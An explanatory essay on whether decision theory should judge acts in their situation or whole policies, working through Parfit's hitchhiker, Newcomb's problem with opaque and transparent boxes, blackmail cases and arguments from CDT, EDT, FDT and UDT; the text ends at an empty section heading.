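# Should a decision theory judge the act in its situation or the policy behind it?

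## Choosing an act and choosing a policy

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what will follow from its choice. Most decision theorists agree that the agent should weigh the value of each possible outcome by its probability and prefer the option with the highest total. They disagree about whether to evaluate acts or policies this way. Some evaluate the act in the situation the agent actually faces. Others evaluate the agent's whole policy, a rule that fixes an act for every situation the agent might face, and ask the agent to follow the best policy even when it leads to an act that looks foolish in the moment.

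The two approaches usually lead to the same behaviour, but they differ when someone else forecasts what the agent will do and acts on that forecast first.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a traveller whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other driver for miles stops, and the traveller offers her a large reward for a lift home, but he can pay it only on arrival. He never does what he believes will be worse for him, and once he is home, paying would be worse for him. He knows he would not pay, and he cannot lie convincingly because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. The driver can tell, so he spends the night in the desert. He cannot solve the problem by resolving to keep his word because, as Parfit points out, nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do.

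Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, raised the stakes and added numbers. In their version the traveller will die without a lift. Rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller, the driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in town, and she has no way to enforce the bargain, but she can tell whether a promise is honest with 99% accuracy. The dollars stand for utility, which is the decision theorist's measure of how much an agent values an outcome. If death in the desert counts as zero, and the driver errs equally often about people who would pay and people who would not, the two policies open to the traveller are worth:

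- pay on reaching town: 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010
- refuse on reaching town: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Paying is the better policy by a factor of almost a hundred. But once the traveller is safe in town, with the driver waiting by the cash machine, paying leaves $999,000 and refusing leaves $1,000,000. Refusing is then the better act by $1,000, because the rescue has already happened.

Paying can be the better policy even if the driver is much less than 99% accurate. If p is the chance that she forecasts correctly, the policies tie when p × $999,000 = (1 − p) × $1,000,000, which gives p = 1,000/1,999, or about 0.50025. If she tosses a coin, refusing is better by $500 on average, but if she is right 51% of the time, paying is better by $19,490. Accuracy matters only because it makes the driver treat travellers who would pay differently from those who would not. If she rescues 96% of those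 who would pay and 95% of those who would not, paying is still the better policy, worth $959,040 on average against $950,000 for refusing.

A tree shows where the conflict comes from:

```
Driver forecasts what the traveller would do in town
 |
 +-- forecast: would refuse --> drives off ............ $0
 |
 +-- forecast: would pay -----> drives to town
                                  |
                                  +-- traveller pays ...... $999,000
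                                  |
                                  +-- traveller refuses ... $1,000,000

Chance of reaching town:  0.99 for a traveller whose policy is to pay
                          0.01 for a traveller whose policy is to refuse
```

In an ordinary decision tree, the chances at an early branch do not depend on what the agent would do at a later one. Suppose the traveller had a fixed chance q of reaching town, whatever his policy. Paying would then be worth q × $999,000 and refusing q × $1,000,000. Refusing would be better whether he chose in the desert or in town, so planning ahead would never conflict with choosing on the spot. In the actual problem, q depends on what he would choose at the last branch. *Parfit's Hitchhiker* (LessWrong wiki, 2022) notes that this produces an odd order, in which the benefit comes before the sacrifice that secures it.

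### The two targets

A situation is what the agent knows when it chooses, together with the options open to it. An act is the option the agent takes in one situation, and a policy assigns an act to every situation the agent might face. The traveller chooses in only one situation, being in town, so his policy is a single instruction. The prior is the set of probabilities the agent holds before it learns which situation it is in. Expected utility is the sum of the values of the outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In Parfit's example, an act has a nine in ten chance of bringing a benefit B and a one in ten chance of a loss of 2B, so its expected benefit is 0.9B − 0.2B, or 0.7B.

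The situation target is to never take an option that is worse given what the agent knows when it chooses. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his criticisms, holds a view of this kind. Discussing *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) with readers, he proposed judging a theory by its results across a wide range of decision problems, no matter how they came about. The policy target is to follow the policy with the highest expected utility, judged before the agent learns which situation it is in, so how the problem came about matters a lot.

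No traveller in the desert can meet both targets, because the policy target requires him to pay in town and the situation target requires him to refuse. Tossing a coin in town does not help, since he takes the worse option whenever the coin makes him pay. The only policy that avoids this is always refusing, which is worth $10,000. If he could sign an enforceable contract in the desert, the conflict would vanish, because he could no longer refuse in town.

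Yudkowsky and Soares would object to the word "worse", because in their view each decision theory has its own way of imagining the alternatives and so its own standard for comparing them. A traveller who imagines refusing, and imagines the driver's forecast changing to match, will find refusal much worse. The situation target does not allow this, because it holds fixed whatever the agent has already observed, and a traveller in town has observed that he got there.

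### Newcomb's problem with a closed box

Most of the literature uses a different example, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing.

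In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) lists the conditions this must meet to be a real puzzle. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. It fills the boxes before the agent deliberates, and nobody can change the contents afterwards. The agent has ample time to think and may reach a new view. The predictor is right equally often about one-boxers and two-boxers, and the agent knows nothing about itself that suggests a different rate in its own case. The agent cares only about the money from this one episode, so it has no reason to build a reputation.

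The argument for taking one box is that someone who does so has very probably been forecast to, and will find the million, whereas someone who takes both will probably find only the thousand. The argument for taking both is that the contents are settled before the choice, so whatever they are, taking both yields $1,000 more than taking one. Neal counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus.

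The two arguments correspond to the two established theories. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose effects have the highest expected utility. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, gives compact formulas for both. With a term added for what the agent has observed, as Yudkowsky and Soares write them, they are:

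- EDT: choose the act a that maximises E(U | A = a, X = x)
- CDT: choose the act a that maximises E(U | do(A = a), X = x)

U is utility, E is expected value, A is the act, x is the agent's observations, and the bar means "given". The expression do(A = a), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, stands for an outside intervention that sets the act to a and changes only what the act causes.

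In Sjölander's running example, a genetic lesion makes people prone to smoke and also gives them cancer. EDT's formula averages over the people who smoke, among whom the lesion is common. CDT's formula averages over everyone as if something had made them all smoke, which doesn't change the share of people with the lesion.

When the box is opaque and the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected value under EDT is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for taking one box and 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 for taking both, so an agent following EDT takes one. Under CDT, the chance that the box is full is some number r that the act cannot change. Taking one box is then worth r × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more for any r, so an agent following CDT takes both.

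CDT and EDT disagree about how to evaluate an act in a given situation, but agents following either theory look for the best act given what they know at the moment of choice.

### Newcomb's problem with both boxes open

Make the second box transparent too. The agent can now see whether the million is there before choosing.

This version must be stated carefully, because an agent can set out to refute the predictor. Someone who takes one box if and only if that box is empty makes every forecast wrong, which contradicts the assumption that the predictor is reliable. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, avoid the contradiction by having the predictor forecast only what the agent would do on seeing the box full. The predictor puts the million in if and only if it expects the agent to take one box then. The forecast is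 about part of the agent's policy, and it has a definite right answer even for an agent who will never see a full box.

The hitchhiker's driver makes the same kind of forecast. When she leaves behind a man who would refuse to pay her in town, she acts on a choice he never gets to make. In *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), Stuart Armstrong calls such a forecaster a counterfactual predictor and compares it to an opponent in a game. A player proposing how to split a sum of money, who expects the other player to reject a greedy offer, also acts on a response that may never happen.

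An agent facing transparent boxes might find itself in either of two situations, with two acts in each, so there are four policies. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time they are worth:

| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| take one | take both | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| take one | take one | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 |
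| take both | take both | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
| take both | take one | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,010 |

The best policy is to leave the $1,000 behind when the million is in view and to take it otherwise. But an agent looking at a full box can have $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking one. The best act and the best policy conflict here as they do in the desert case. Leaving the small box behind corresponds to paying, and finding the million corresponds to being rescued. If $1,000 is subtracted from every outcome, the first row becomes $989,010 and the third $10,000, which are the values of paying and refusing in the desert. In both cases, the two policies tie at an accuracy of 0.50025.

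Yudkowsky and Soares also treat the two cases as equivalent, and they suspect that framing explains why some philosophers nevertheless feel that the traveller should pay but the agent in front of two full boxes should take both. The hitchhiker story makes death in the desert vivid, and it has moral overtones, since refusing to pay means cheating someone who saved your life. The box problem lacks those overtones, and the thousand dollars is in plain sight. Anyone who judges the two cases differently must be relying on something other than the payoffs and probabilities.

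### Theories that look past the situation

With both boxes open, CDT and EDT agents take both. CDT gives the same answer as before, because the act still cannot cause the box to be full or empty. EDT's answer changes. When the box was closed, taking only that box was good evidence that it held a million, but now the agent has already seen what is inside, so its choice provides no further evidence. In the hitchhiker's town both agents refuse to pay, for the same reasons.

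Two newer theories recommend one-boxing and paying. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares introduced, has an agent choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts that procedure. They compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world. If 6288 + 1048 had a different sum, both calculators would display it. On this account, an accurate predictor has something like a second calculator working on the agent's own problem. So an FDT agent in front of a full box reasons that if it chose to take both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen this and left that box empty, and it takes only the one. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) say that the agent asks which output of its decision function, rather than which physical act, would bring about the best outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares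 concede that they have no general method for working out what else would differ if a mathematical function had a different output, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is the plainest example of a theory that judges policies. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior and then does what that policy prescribes for its situation. It is "updateless" because the agent does not revise the probabilities it uses to rank policies when it learns which situation it faces. It uses that information only to find which part of the policy to carry out. The difference from FDT is small in practice. Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a choice among acts, but mention that they prefer a version in which the agent chooses among policies. MacDermott and colleagues remark that the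 two theories are hard to compare because neither has a full formal definition, though both seem intended to capture the same notion of dependence.

### Two separate disagreements

MacDermott and colleagues show that decision theories differ on two questions. The first is how the agent connects its choice to the rest of the world, whether through causation, evidence, or the logical link that FDT relies on. The second is whether the agent evaluates an act given its observations or a whole policy without conditioning on them. Either answer to the second question can be combined with any answer to the first, so the debate is more than a dispute between causal and evidential reasoning with FDT and UDT on the evidential side.

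Their results cover three problems. The third is a prisoner's dilemma against a twin, in which the agent and an exact copy choose in separate rooms whether to cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

| Theory | Opaque box | Transparent boxes | Twin |
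|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| EDT applied to policies | one box | one box | cooperate |
| CDT applied to policies | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, theories that evaluate acts recommend a different choice from theories that evaluate policies, whether their reasoning is causal or evidential. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent observes nothing before choosing, so a policy is the same as an act and evaluating policies changes nothing. Causal and evidential reasoners still choose differently in that case.

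CDT applied to policies belongs in the one-box column because an agent's policy exists before the forecast and the predictor reads it, so changing the policy causes a different forecast. An agent who reasons this way defects against a twin in another room, because changing her own policy does not cause the twin to change hers.

Choosing among policies is not enough to make an agent take one box when the boxes are open. The agent must also set aside its observation while it ranks the policies. If it first takes into account that the box is full, "take both" wins by $1,000, just as it did among acts. The agent moves from the situation target to the policy target by going back to the prior. This step is more contentious than the phrase "choosing a policy" suggests, because the agent must rank its options by odds it now knows are out of date.

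### What "never doing something silly" can mean

People on both sides of the dispute claim that an agent who follows their advice never has to do something silly. This can mean that the agent never picks the worse option once it is in a situation, which is the situation target. It can also mean that the agent keeps itself out of bad situations, which is often what defenders of policies have in mind.

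Schwarz's blackmail case shows how easily the two sides can end up answering different questions. A person has a secret that would ruin him, and a blackmailer will keep it for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is very good at telling who would pay and seldom blackmails anyone else. If she is right 99% of the time, then out of 10,000 people whose policy is to refuse, she leaves 9,900 alone. The other 100 receive a demand by mistake, refuse to pay, and are ruined. A defender of the policy points to the 9,900, who never had to face the choice. Schwarz points to the 100, who can no longer choose not to be blackmailed, and thinks it would be insane for them not to pay. Armstrong summarizes such exchanges as "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy". The same disagreement arises, with higher stakes and a far rarer error, in William MacAskill's Bomb case, where the policy leads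 an agent to take a box that it knows contains a live bomb.

In the desert the proportions are reversed. Of 10,000 travellers whose policy is to pay, 9,900 reach town, and all of them then hand over $1,000 that no longer buys anything. Nearly everyone who follows the best policy therefore performs the locally worse act. The policy's benefit is that only 100 of them are left behind, compared with 9,900 of 10,000 refusers. A defender of paying can therefore claim to avoid silliness only in the sense of avoiding being left in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares plainly mean it that way when they write that "Parfit's desert is stacked high with the corpses of such agents", referring to agents who would give in to the temptation to keep the money.

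Someone who holds the situation target can accept all of these counts. For example, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), grants that people are better off being disposed to refuse blackmail, but still holds that once the demand has arrived, the rational thing is to pay.

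## The case for judging each act in the situation where it is made

People who think the blackmail victim should pay often start with a simpler kind of case, in which the agent knows exactly what each option will bring. It is hard to see what could justify taking the worse option in such a case. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill turned this thought into a principle and argued that any plausible decision theory must respect it.

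### Choosing under certainty

MacAskill calls the principle Guaranteed Payoffs. If a decision-maker is certain which state of nature she is in and how much utility each action would give her, she "should choose the action that maximises utility". A state of nature is the way the world is apart from her choice, for example whether the million is in the box.

The formula for expected utility shows why this is so hard to deny. The value of an act a is a weighted sum over the possible states s:

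EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

If the agent is certain which state she is in, that state has a weight of 1 and all others have a weight of 0. The expected-utility sum then reduces to U(a, s), the payoff of the act in that state. For someone looking at a full box, this is $1,001,000 for taking both boxes and $1,000,000 for taking one. Causal and evidential reasoners both get this result. An agent who still prefers the smaller payoff must be giving weight to states that she knows are not actual.

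In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells treat choices where the agent knows the actual value of each option as the easy part of decision theory. They define an option's actual value as the value of the outcome that would result if the agent chose it. When she knows these values, she may choose an option if and only if no other option has a higher one. Spencer and Wells compare this to a remark by Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 imagined a person with no doubts about anything and supposed that he would always do what he thought led to the most good.

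One might object that nobody is ever completely certain of a fact about the world. MacAskill replies that this depends on what counts as evidence, since a person gives probability 1 to whatever belongs to her evidence, and that a similar principle could cover cases of near certainty. For Newcomb's problem, David Lewis calculated in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that an evidential reasoner should take one box only if the million is more likely by over 0.001 when she takes one box than when she takes both, because the thousand dollars she gives up is a thousandth of the million. If she is more than 99.9% sure that the box in front of her is full whichever choice she makes, the difference must be smaller than that, so she should take both. A causal reasoner takes both boxes however unsure she is of what she sees.

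FDT and UDT break the principle when both boxes are open. They also break it in Bomb, where MacAskill considers their recommendation worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends.

### The dominance argument

When the second box is closed, the agent doesn't know which state she is in, and two-boxers need a longer argument. Spencer and Wells set out the standard one, which runs as follows:

1. The opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the agent knows that she can't affect which.
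2. If it holds the million, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000.
3. If it holds nothing, taking both yields $1,000 and taking one yields $0.
4. In either state, then, taking both yields $1,000 more.
5. It is irrational to choose an option that does worse than another in every state, if the agent knows that she has no causal influence over the states.
6. The agent should therefore take both.

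The condition about causal influence in step 5 is essential. In an example Spencer and Wells adapt, an extortionist tells a moviegoer that he will leave her windshield alone if she pays him $10 and smash it if she doesn't. Whether the windshield ends up broken or whole, she is $10 better off if she hasn't paid. But she should obviously pay, because a new windshield costs $1,000 and whether she pays determines whether she needs one. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the agent's choice has no effect on what the box contains.

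The case for two-boxing assumes less when the boxes are transparent. An evidential reasoner accepts steps 1 to 4 but rejects step 5, because she takes her own choice as a sign of what is in the box. If the box is opened, she can see whether step 2 or step 3 describes her case. She no longer has to reason across states, so she doesn't need step 5. A single comparison of payoffs, the fact that the money will stay where it is, and Guaranteed Payoffs are enough to conclude that she should take both boxes.

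This is why one-boxers and two-boxers can agree about the open version. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* describes two game-show contestants, Erica and Chloe. When the box is closed, Erica takes only that one and Chloe takes both. In an earlier round with open boxes, a third contestant, Fred, found the million and left the thousand behind. Chloe and Erica agree that Fred did the wrong thing. Erica doesn't think this counts against her one-boxing, because two people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires, and Fred, unlike her, could see the million.

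A writer in Scientific American (1974) asked what one should choose in an intermediate case, where other people can see into the closed box from the far side. An onlooker who wants the agent to get as much money as possible will hope she takes both boxes, whether he sees a million dollars in the closed one or nothing. If the front of the box were opened too, she would learn only what he already knows.

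Some two-boxers also reject step 5. Spencer and Wells describe a case in which an agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor, the Frustrater, has divided $100 between the boxes. If he expected her to take one box, he put all the money in the other, and if he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. A causal reasoner's expected values for the two boxes always add up to $100, so she values at least one of them at $50 or more and never takes the envelope. Spencer and Wells think she should, since anyone who picks a box will probably find it empty. They develop the case into a counterexample to step 5 and defend two-boxing by linking rational choice to actual value instead. If they are right, the standard argument fails for closed boxes, but the argument for taking both open boxes is unaffected because it doesn't use that step.

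### What the agent can still choose

Spencer and Wells define an agent's options as the propositions she can make true by choosing. This definition supports the claim that a decision theory's advice is for someone already in a particular situation. The traveller in town can make it true that he pays or that he keeps the money, but not that the driver left him in the desert, because she has already driven him to town.

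Schwarz makes the same point about the blackmail victim, for whom escaping the demand "isn't on the table". Lewis had made it about Newcomb's closed boxes decades earlier. One-boxers, he wrote, see a choice between a million and a thousand, but two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million". They could only decide whether to add a thousand to whatever was there. A person of a different character might have received a better offer, but knowing this does little to help the chooser decide among the options he has.

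Schwarz also objects to how FDT assigns value to an act. According to FDT, refusing blackmail is good because it makes a demand less likely. But when no demand arrives, nobody refuses anything, so the act gets its high value from scenarios in which the agent doesn't perform it. Someone who evaluates policies can answer that an agent can have a policy of refusing even if no one ever blackmails them. That is a fair answer for a policy, but the victim has to decide which of two acts to perform.

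Other defenders of FDT argue that if the predictor works by simulating the agent, she can't tell whether she is the simulation, whose choice will decide what goes into the box. Guaranteed Payoffs wouldn't apply, since she would no longer be certain of her state. Bentham's Bulldog replies that one can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious agent knows she isn't the simulation. He adds that a self-interested simulation would have no reason to care how much money the real person gets. This second reply depends on what the agent values, since an agent who cared about her original would have a reason to take one box. But the appeal to simulation doesn't help Parfit's traveller, because the driver reads his blushes and tone of voice and doesn't need to simulate him.

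### The price of the principle

Guaranteed Payoffs has consequences that many people find hard to accept. Under this principle, the traveller in town should refuse to pay, because he knows what paying and refusing will each bring. Similarly, someone who has already had the benefit of a promise should break it if keeping it would only make her worse off. The principle also undermines deterrence. In Schwarz's fuller version of the blackmail story, the victim can respond by exposing the blackmailer, which would also make his own secret public. If she expected this, she would leave him alone, but once she has made her demand, exposing her hurts him more than paying, so he should not do it. Someone who is known to act on the principle can't get a lift by promising to pay later or frighten off a blackmailer, and if others can predict him well, they won't rely on his word when keeping it would leave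 him worse off.

Part of the reply is that payoffs include everything the agent cares about. A traveller who would rather lose $1,000 than cheat his rescuer does best by paying, so the principle requires him to pay. Breaking a promise usually has bad consequences later too, and these also count. Schwarz relies on this point when he considers how evolution, or an engineer, might produce agents who resist blackmail. Such agents could be given a different decision theory, or a sense of pride that makes them prefer ruin for both themselves and the blackmailer to submission. With that preference, they should refuse according to CDT. Schwarz admits that these proud agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, whether or not they could see what was inside, but he thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours.

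Changing what people care about doesn't help the traveller as Parfit describes him, who never does what he believes will be worse for him. Those who judge acts by the situation accept that this man should refuse to pay. If the driver leaves him behind, they think he was unlucky in what he was offered but made no mistake. A mistake is indeed hard to find, since in the desert he asked for a lift and offered a reward, and nothing else he could have done there would have made the driver believe him. If she misjudges him and takes him home, he keeps his money, which is the better of his two options. When Erica asks Gallow's Chloe why she isn't rich, Chloe similarly protests that Erica had more money in front of her.

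"Unlucky" is an odd word for a traveller whose driver leaves 99 out of 100 people like him in the desert because of what they would do in town. Gallow's Erica similarly argues that Chloe's bad luck was predictable given how she chose. The traveller's misfortune comes from his own character, and is luck only in the sense that he couldn't choose a different character on the spot. A critic who thinks that rationality covers character as well as choice will not accept this as an excuse, and Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. Lewis likewise called the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers over closed boxes a standoff.

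### The sleeper and the leg

The hitchhiker case may be persuasive partly because it involves gratitude and fair dealing. Bentham's Bulldog offers a case without either. Everyone is in a deep sleep. A predictor simulates you and forecasts whether, thirty years after waking, you would painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. He wakes you if he expects you to do it and leaves you asleep if he doesn't. His forecasts are 99.9% accurate, and waking up is very good for you.

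Suppose that waking is worth 100 units of utility, that losing the leg costs 10, and that sleeping on counts as zero. The two policies are then worth:

- cut off the leg: 0.999 × 90 = 89.91
- keep the leg: 0.001 × 100 = 0.1

Cutting off the leg remains the better policy unless losing it would remove about 99.9% of the value of waking. So if a decision theory judges the policy, it implies that a person who has been awake for thirty years should cut off the leg. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is crazy, because the chance that such a person is awake is already 100% and the injury can't raise it.

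The payoffs have the same structure as the hitchhiker's, with the benefit first and the sacrifice afterwards. But the sleeper made no promise, and nobody gains from his injury. A reader who would pay the driver but keep the leg can't explain the difference by that structure. The natural explanation is that the hitchhiker owes the driver something. If he cares about that debt, it belongs among his payoffs, and Guaranteed Payoffs can allow for it. The sleeper's case therefore weakens the hitchhiker's as evidence for judging policies.

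It also differs from Bomb, where the best policy ends in disaster only once in a trillion trillion times. Of 1,000 sleepers whose policy is to cut, 999 wake up and all 999 must lose a leg. Defenders of the policy therefore can't dismiss the injury as a freak event. They have to argue that it is worth accepting, because only one in 1,000 of those who would keep the leg ever wakes. Their opponents reply that every one of the 999 could keep both the life and the leg. Intuition may be a poor guide here, because it is hard to believe that anyone could predict such an act thirty years ahead with 99.9% accuracy, and readers who don't really believe it will naturally see no point in the injury.

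### How philosophers answer Newcomb's problem

Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report the latest PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, which they ran in October and November 2020. They invited 7,685 people, and 1,785 completed it. Of the 1,071 who answered the question on Newcomb's problem, 418 (39%) accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes and 334 (31%) towards taking one. Most of the others were undecided or gave some other reply. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, another 714 skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough.

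Specialists lean more heavily towards two boxes. Of the 48 decision theorists who answered, 73% chose two boxes and 21% chose one, according to the blog post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, whose author favours one-boxing. The sample is so small that each person accounts for about two percentage points. Bourget and Chalmers do not claim that the majority view is a guide to the truth, since it isn't clear that philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

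The survey asked only whether to take one box or two, and didn't mention open boxes or policies. Some of the 31% may be evidential reasoners like Erica, who would take both boxes once they could see inside, and others may think the best policy determines what to do. The figures don't distinguish the two groups. The two-box answers are a little more informative, since someone who takes both boxes without knowing what is in them is unlikely to leave $1,000 behind when she can see the million. But she might still pay the driver in the desert case because she thinks she owes the money.

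Bentham's Bulldog says that no academic decision theorists accept FDT. That doesn't measure support for judging the policy behind an act, because philosophers have defended similar ideas under other names. In his referee report, Schwarz named two that Yudkowsky and Soares had not mentioned: a theory by Justin Fisher based on dispositions, and one that David Gauthier put forward in *Morals by Agreement*.

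## The case for judging policies by their expected results

People who judge policies accept the arithmetic behind Guaranteed Payoffs, but they think the comparison starts too late, because we should judge the agent's whole way of responding. Schwarz, though a critic, fairly describes the idea in *On Functional Decision Theory* as judging a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent.

### The rule

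As a formula, the rule is:

π* = argmax E[U | π]

Here π is a policy, U is utility, and E[U | π] is the expected utility of following π, which the agent calculates using the probabilities in its prior. "Argmax" selects the policy with the highest expected utility, called π*. In situation x, the agent then does π*(x), the act that π* assigns to x. Which prior the agent should use is a separate dispute.

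Unlike the formulas for EDT and CDT, this one has no observation x behind the bar.

Wei Dai set out the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He imagines an AI that can read its own source code, S, and treats the world as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. The AI works out how the world would run for each output it might give, and gives the output that leads to the run it prefers. This first version chose an output only for the input at hand. Dai's second version, UDT1.1, chooses a response to every possible input at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, defines it exactly. In slightly simpler notation, the value of a mapping f from inputs to outputs is

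EU(f) = Σ M(f, h) × U(h)

where h is a possible history of the world and M(f, h) is the probability that h would occur if the agent implemented f. The agent can find the best f before it receives any input.

Dai made the change because of a case in which an agent learns that someone has copied it and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and picks A or B, and each gets $10 if the picks differ. If copy 1 looks only for its own best output, it has to guess what picking A implies about copy 2. If it implies that copy 2 also picks A, then by symmetry neither letter earns anything. If it implies that copy 2 picks B, the letters are equally good, so copy 1 may as well pick A, and copy 2 picks A by the same reasoning. An agent that chooses among whole policies avoids this problem. Two of the four policies earn the $10, and both copies will choose the same one as long as they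 break the tie the same way.

A blackmail case from Yudkowsky and Soares is useful for following the rule at the moment of choice. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the victim and as much to herself. Once it is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the victim can stop it. She therefore starts it only if she forecasts that he will pay. Suppose she never misjudges people who would pay, but wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. The victim has just received her demand. He now does three things:

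1. He lists the policies. Only his response to a demand matters, so there are two: pay or refuse.
2. He values each from the start. Someone who would pay always gets a demand and loses $1,000. Someone who would refuse gets one with probability 0.0009 and then loses $1,000,000, which is $900 on average.
3. He looks up what the better policy assigns to his situation, and refuses.

He refuses knowing that it will cost him a million dollars. If the blackmailer's error rate were 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, so he would pay.

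So the policy target doesn't require people to defy every blackmailer. In Schwarz's case, the demand is for $1 and the alternative is ruin. If the blackmailer is 99% accurate, the policy of paying costs 99 cents on average, and the policy of refusing costs 1% of the cost of ruin. Refusing is then the better policy only if ruin costs less than $99. If ruin costs a million dollars, paying is better under both targets unless the blackmailer misjudges refusers less than about once in a million times, so the example is hard for defenders of policies only when she is that accurate.

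### The optimal strategy in a game tree

Defenders of FDT have answered MacAskill by pointing out that this rule is ordinary in game theory. In a game tree with one player, each branching is either the player's move or a chance event. A strategy fixes a move for every point where the player might have to choose, so it is a policy. The optimal strategy is the one with the highest expected payoff from the root. Game theorists often add the requirement that the rest of the strategy also be optimal from each later point taken on its own. On this account, UDT requires only that the strategy be optimal from the root, while CDT imposes the further requirement.

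In most trees dropping it changes nothing that matters. If the chances are fixed, a strategy that is best from the root is also best from every point it might reach, since otherwise the player could improve the whole by improving the part. The two requirements separate when the same choice turns up in the tree twice, and a predictor can bring this about. One way to draw Newcomb's problem with open boxes is to let the forecast be a point where the agent's own choice comes up for the first time:

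```
Forecast: "The box is full. What do you take?"      <- choice F
 |
 +-- one ----> box full 0.99, empty 0.01
 +-- both ---> box full 0.01, empty 0.99
                 |
                 +-- full:  take one or both?       <- choice F again
                 +-- empty: take one or both?       <- choice E
```

The agent has the same information at both points marked F, so a strategy must give the same answer at each. If the strategy also takes both boxes when the second box is empty, answering "one" has an expected value of $990,010 and answering "both" has an expected value of $11,000. Someone who requires the later step to be optimal on its own treats the first answer as fixed, considers only the second F, and takes both boxes.

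Viewed from the start of the decision tree, MacAskill's complaint about Bomb resembles that of a gambler who took a bet he was almost certain to win, lost, and now calls the bet foolish. The comparison is only partly fair, because the gambler has nothing left to decide after losing, whereas the agent who sees the bomb can still pay $100 to take the other box.

The two sides disagree about what a decision problem is. Someone who judges acts by the situation counts only the bomb in the left box and the $100 charge for the right one. Someone who judges policies also counts the prior as part of the problem, so an agent who merely stumbled on the same two boxes would face a different one. They can still accept a version of Guaranteed Payoffs restricted to agents who were certain of everything from the outset, because any policy of taking the left box is bad if the bomb was always going to be there,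 whatever anyone forecast.

### Commitment and information

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that their opponents already value the results of the best policy. CDT and EDT agents who expected to face two open boxes would both commit in advance, if they could, to taking only one. Yudkowsky and Soares reason that if making this commitment is rational, so is predictably acting as though one had made it. An agent who does so spends no resources on the commitment and needs no advance warning.

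The obvious answer is that binding oneself removes an option, and an agent who hasn't bound herself still has that option. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, records an exchange in which an anonymous correspondent made a similar point to Soares, who worked there. The correspondent granted that FDT is best when one looks ahead, but argued that someone who cares only about how her own life goes from here should do whatever CDT recommends now.

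Soares replied that even an agent that can bind itself does badly if it reasons causally about when to do so. In his example, a researcher already holds a copy of an AI's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident of being paid. Before he decides, the AI has a chance to rewrite itself. If it follows CDT, it sees no point in becoming an agent that refuses, because nothing it does now can affect the code he is studying. He therefore foresees that it will pay, releases the virus, and gets his money. Soares concedes that the example wouldn't persuade a consistent follower of CDT, who will say that paying is the best option left, and he offers it instead to people who haven't yet chosen a theory.

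The other argument is that an EDT agent about to face open boxes would pay not to see inside. If she puts on a blindfold before the forecast, she faces the closed-box problem instead. That raises the value of her situation from $11,000 to $990,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. An agent that ranks policies has no such reason to avoid information. It can still do anything it could have done uninformed, by responding the same way no matter what it learns. More information therefore adds policies without removing any, so the best one available can't be worse. The exception is when other people treat the agent differently because it is informed. This argument is the stronger of the two against EDT because it doesn't depend on any view about binding.

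### Playing against an exact copy

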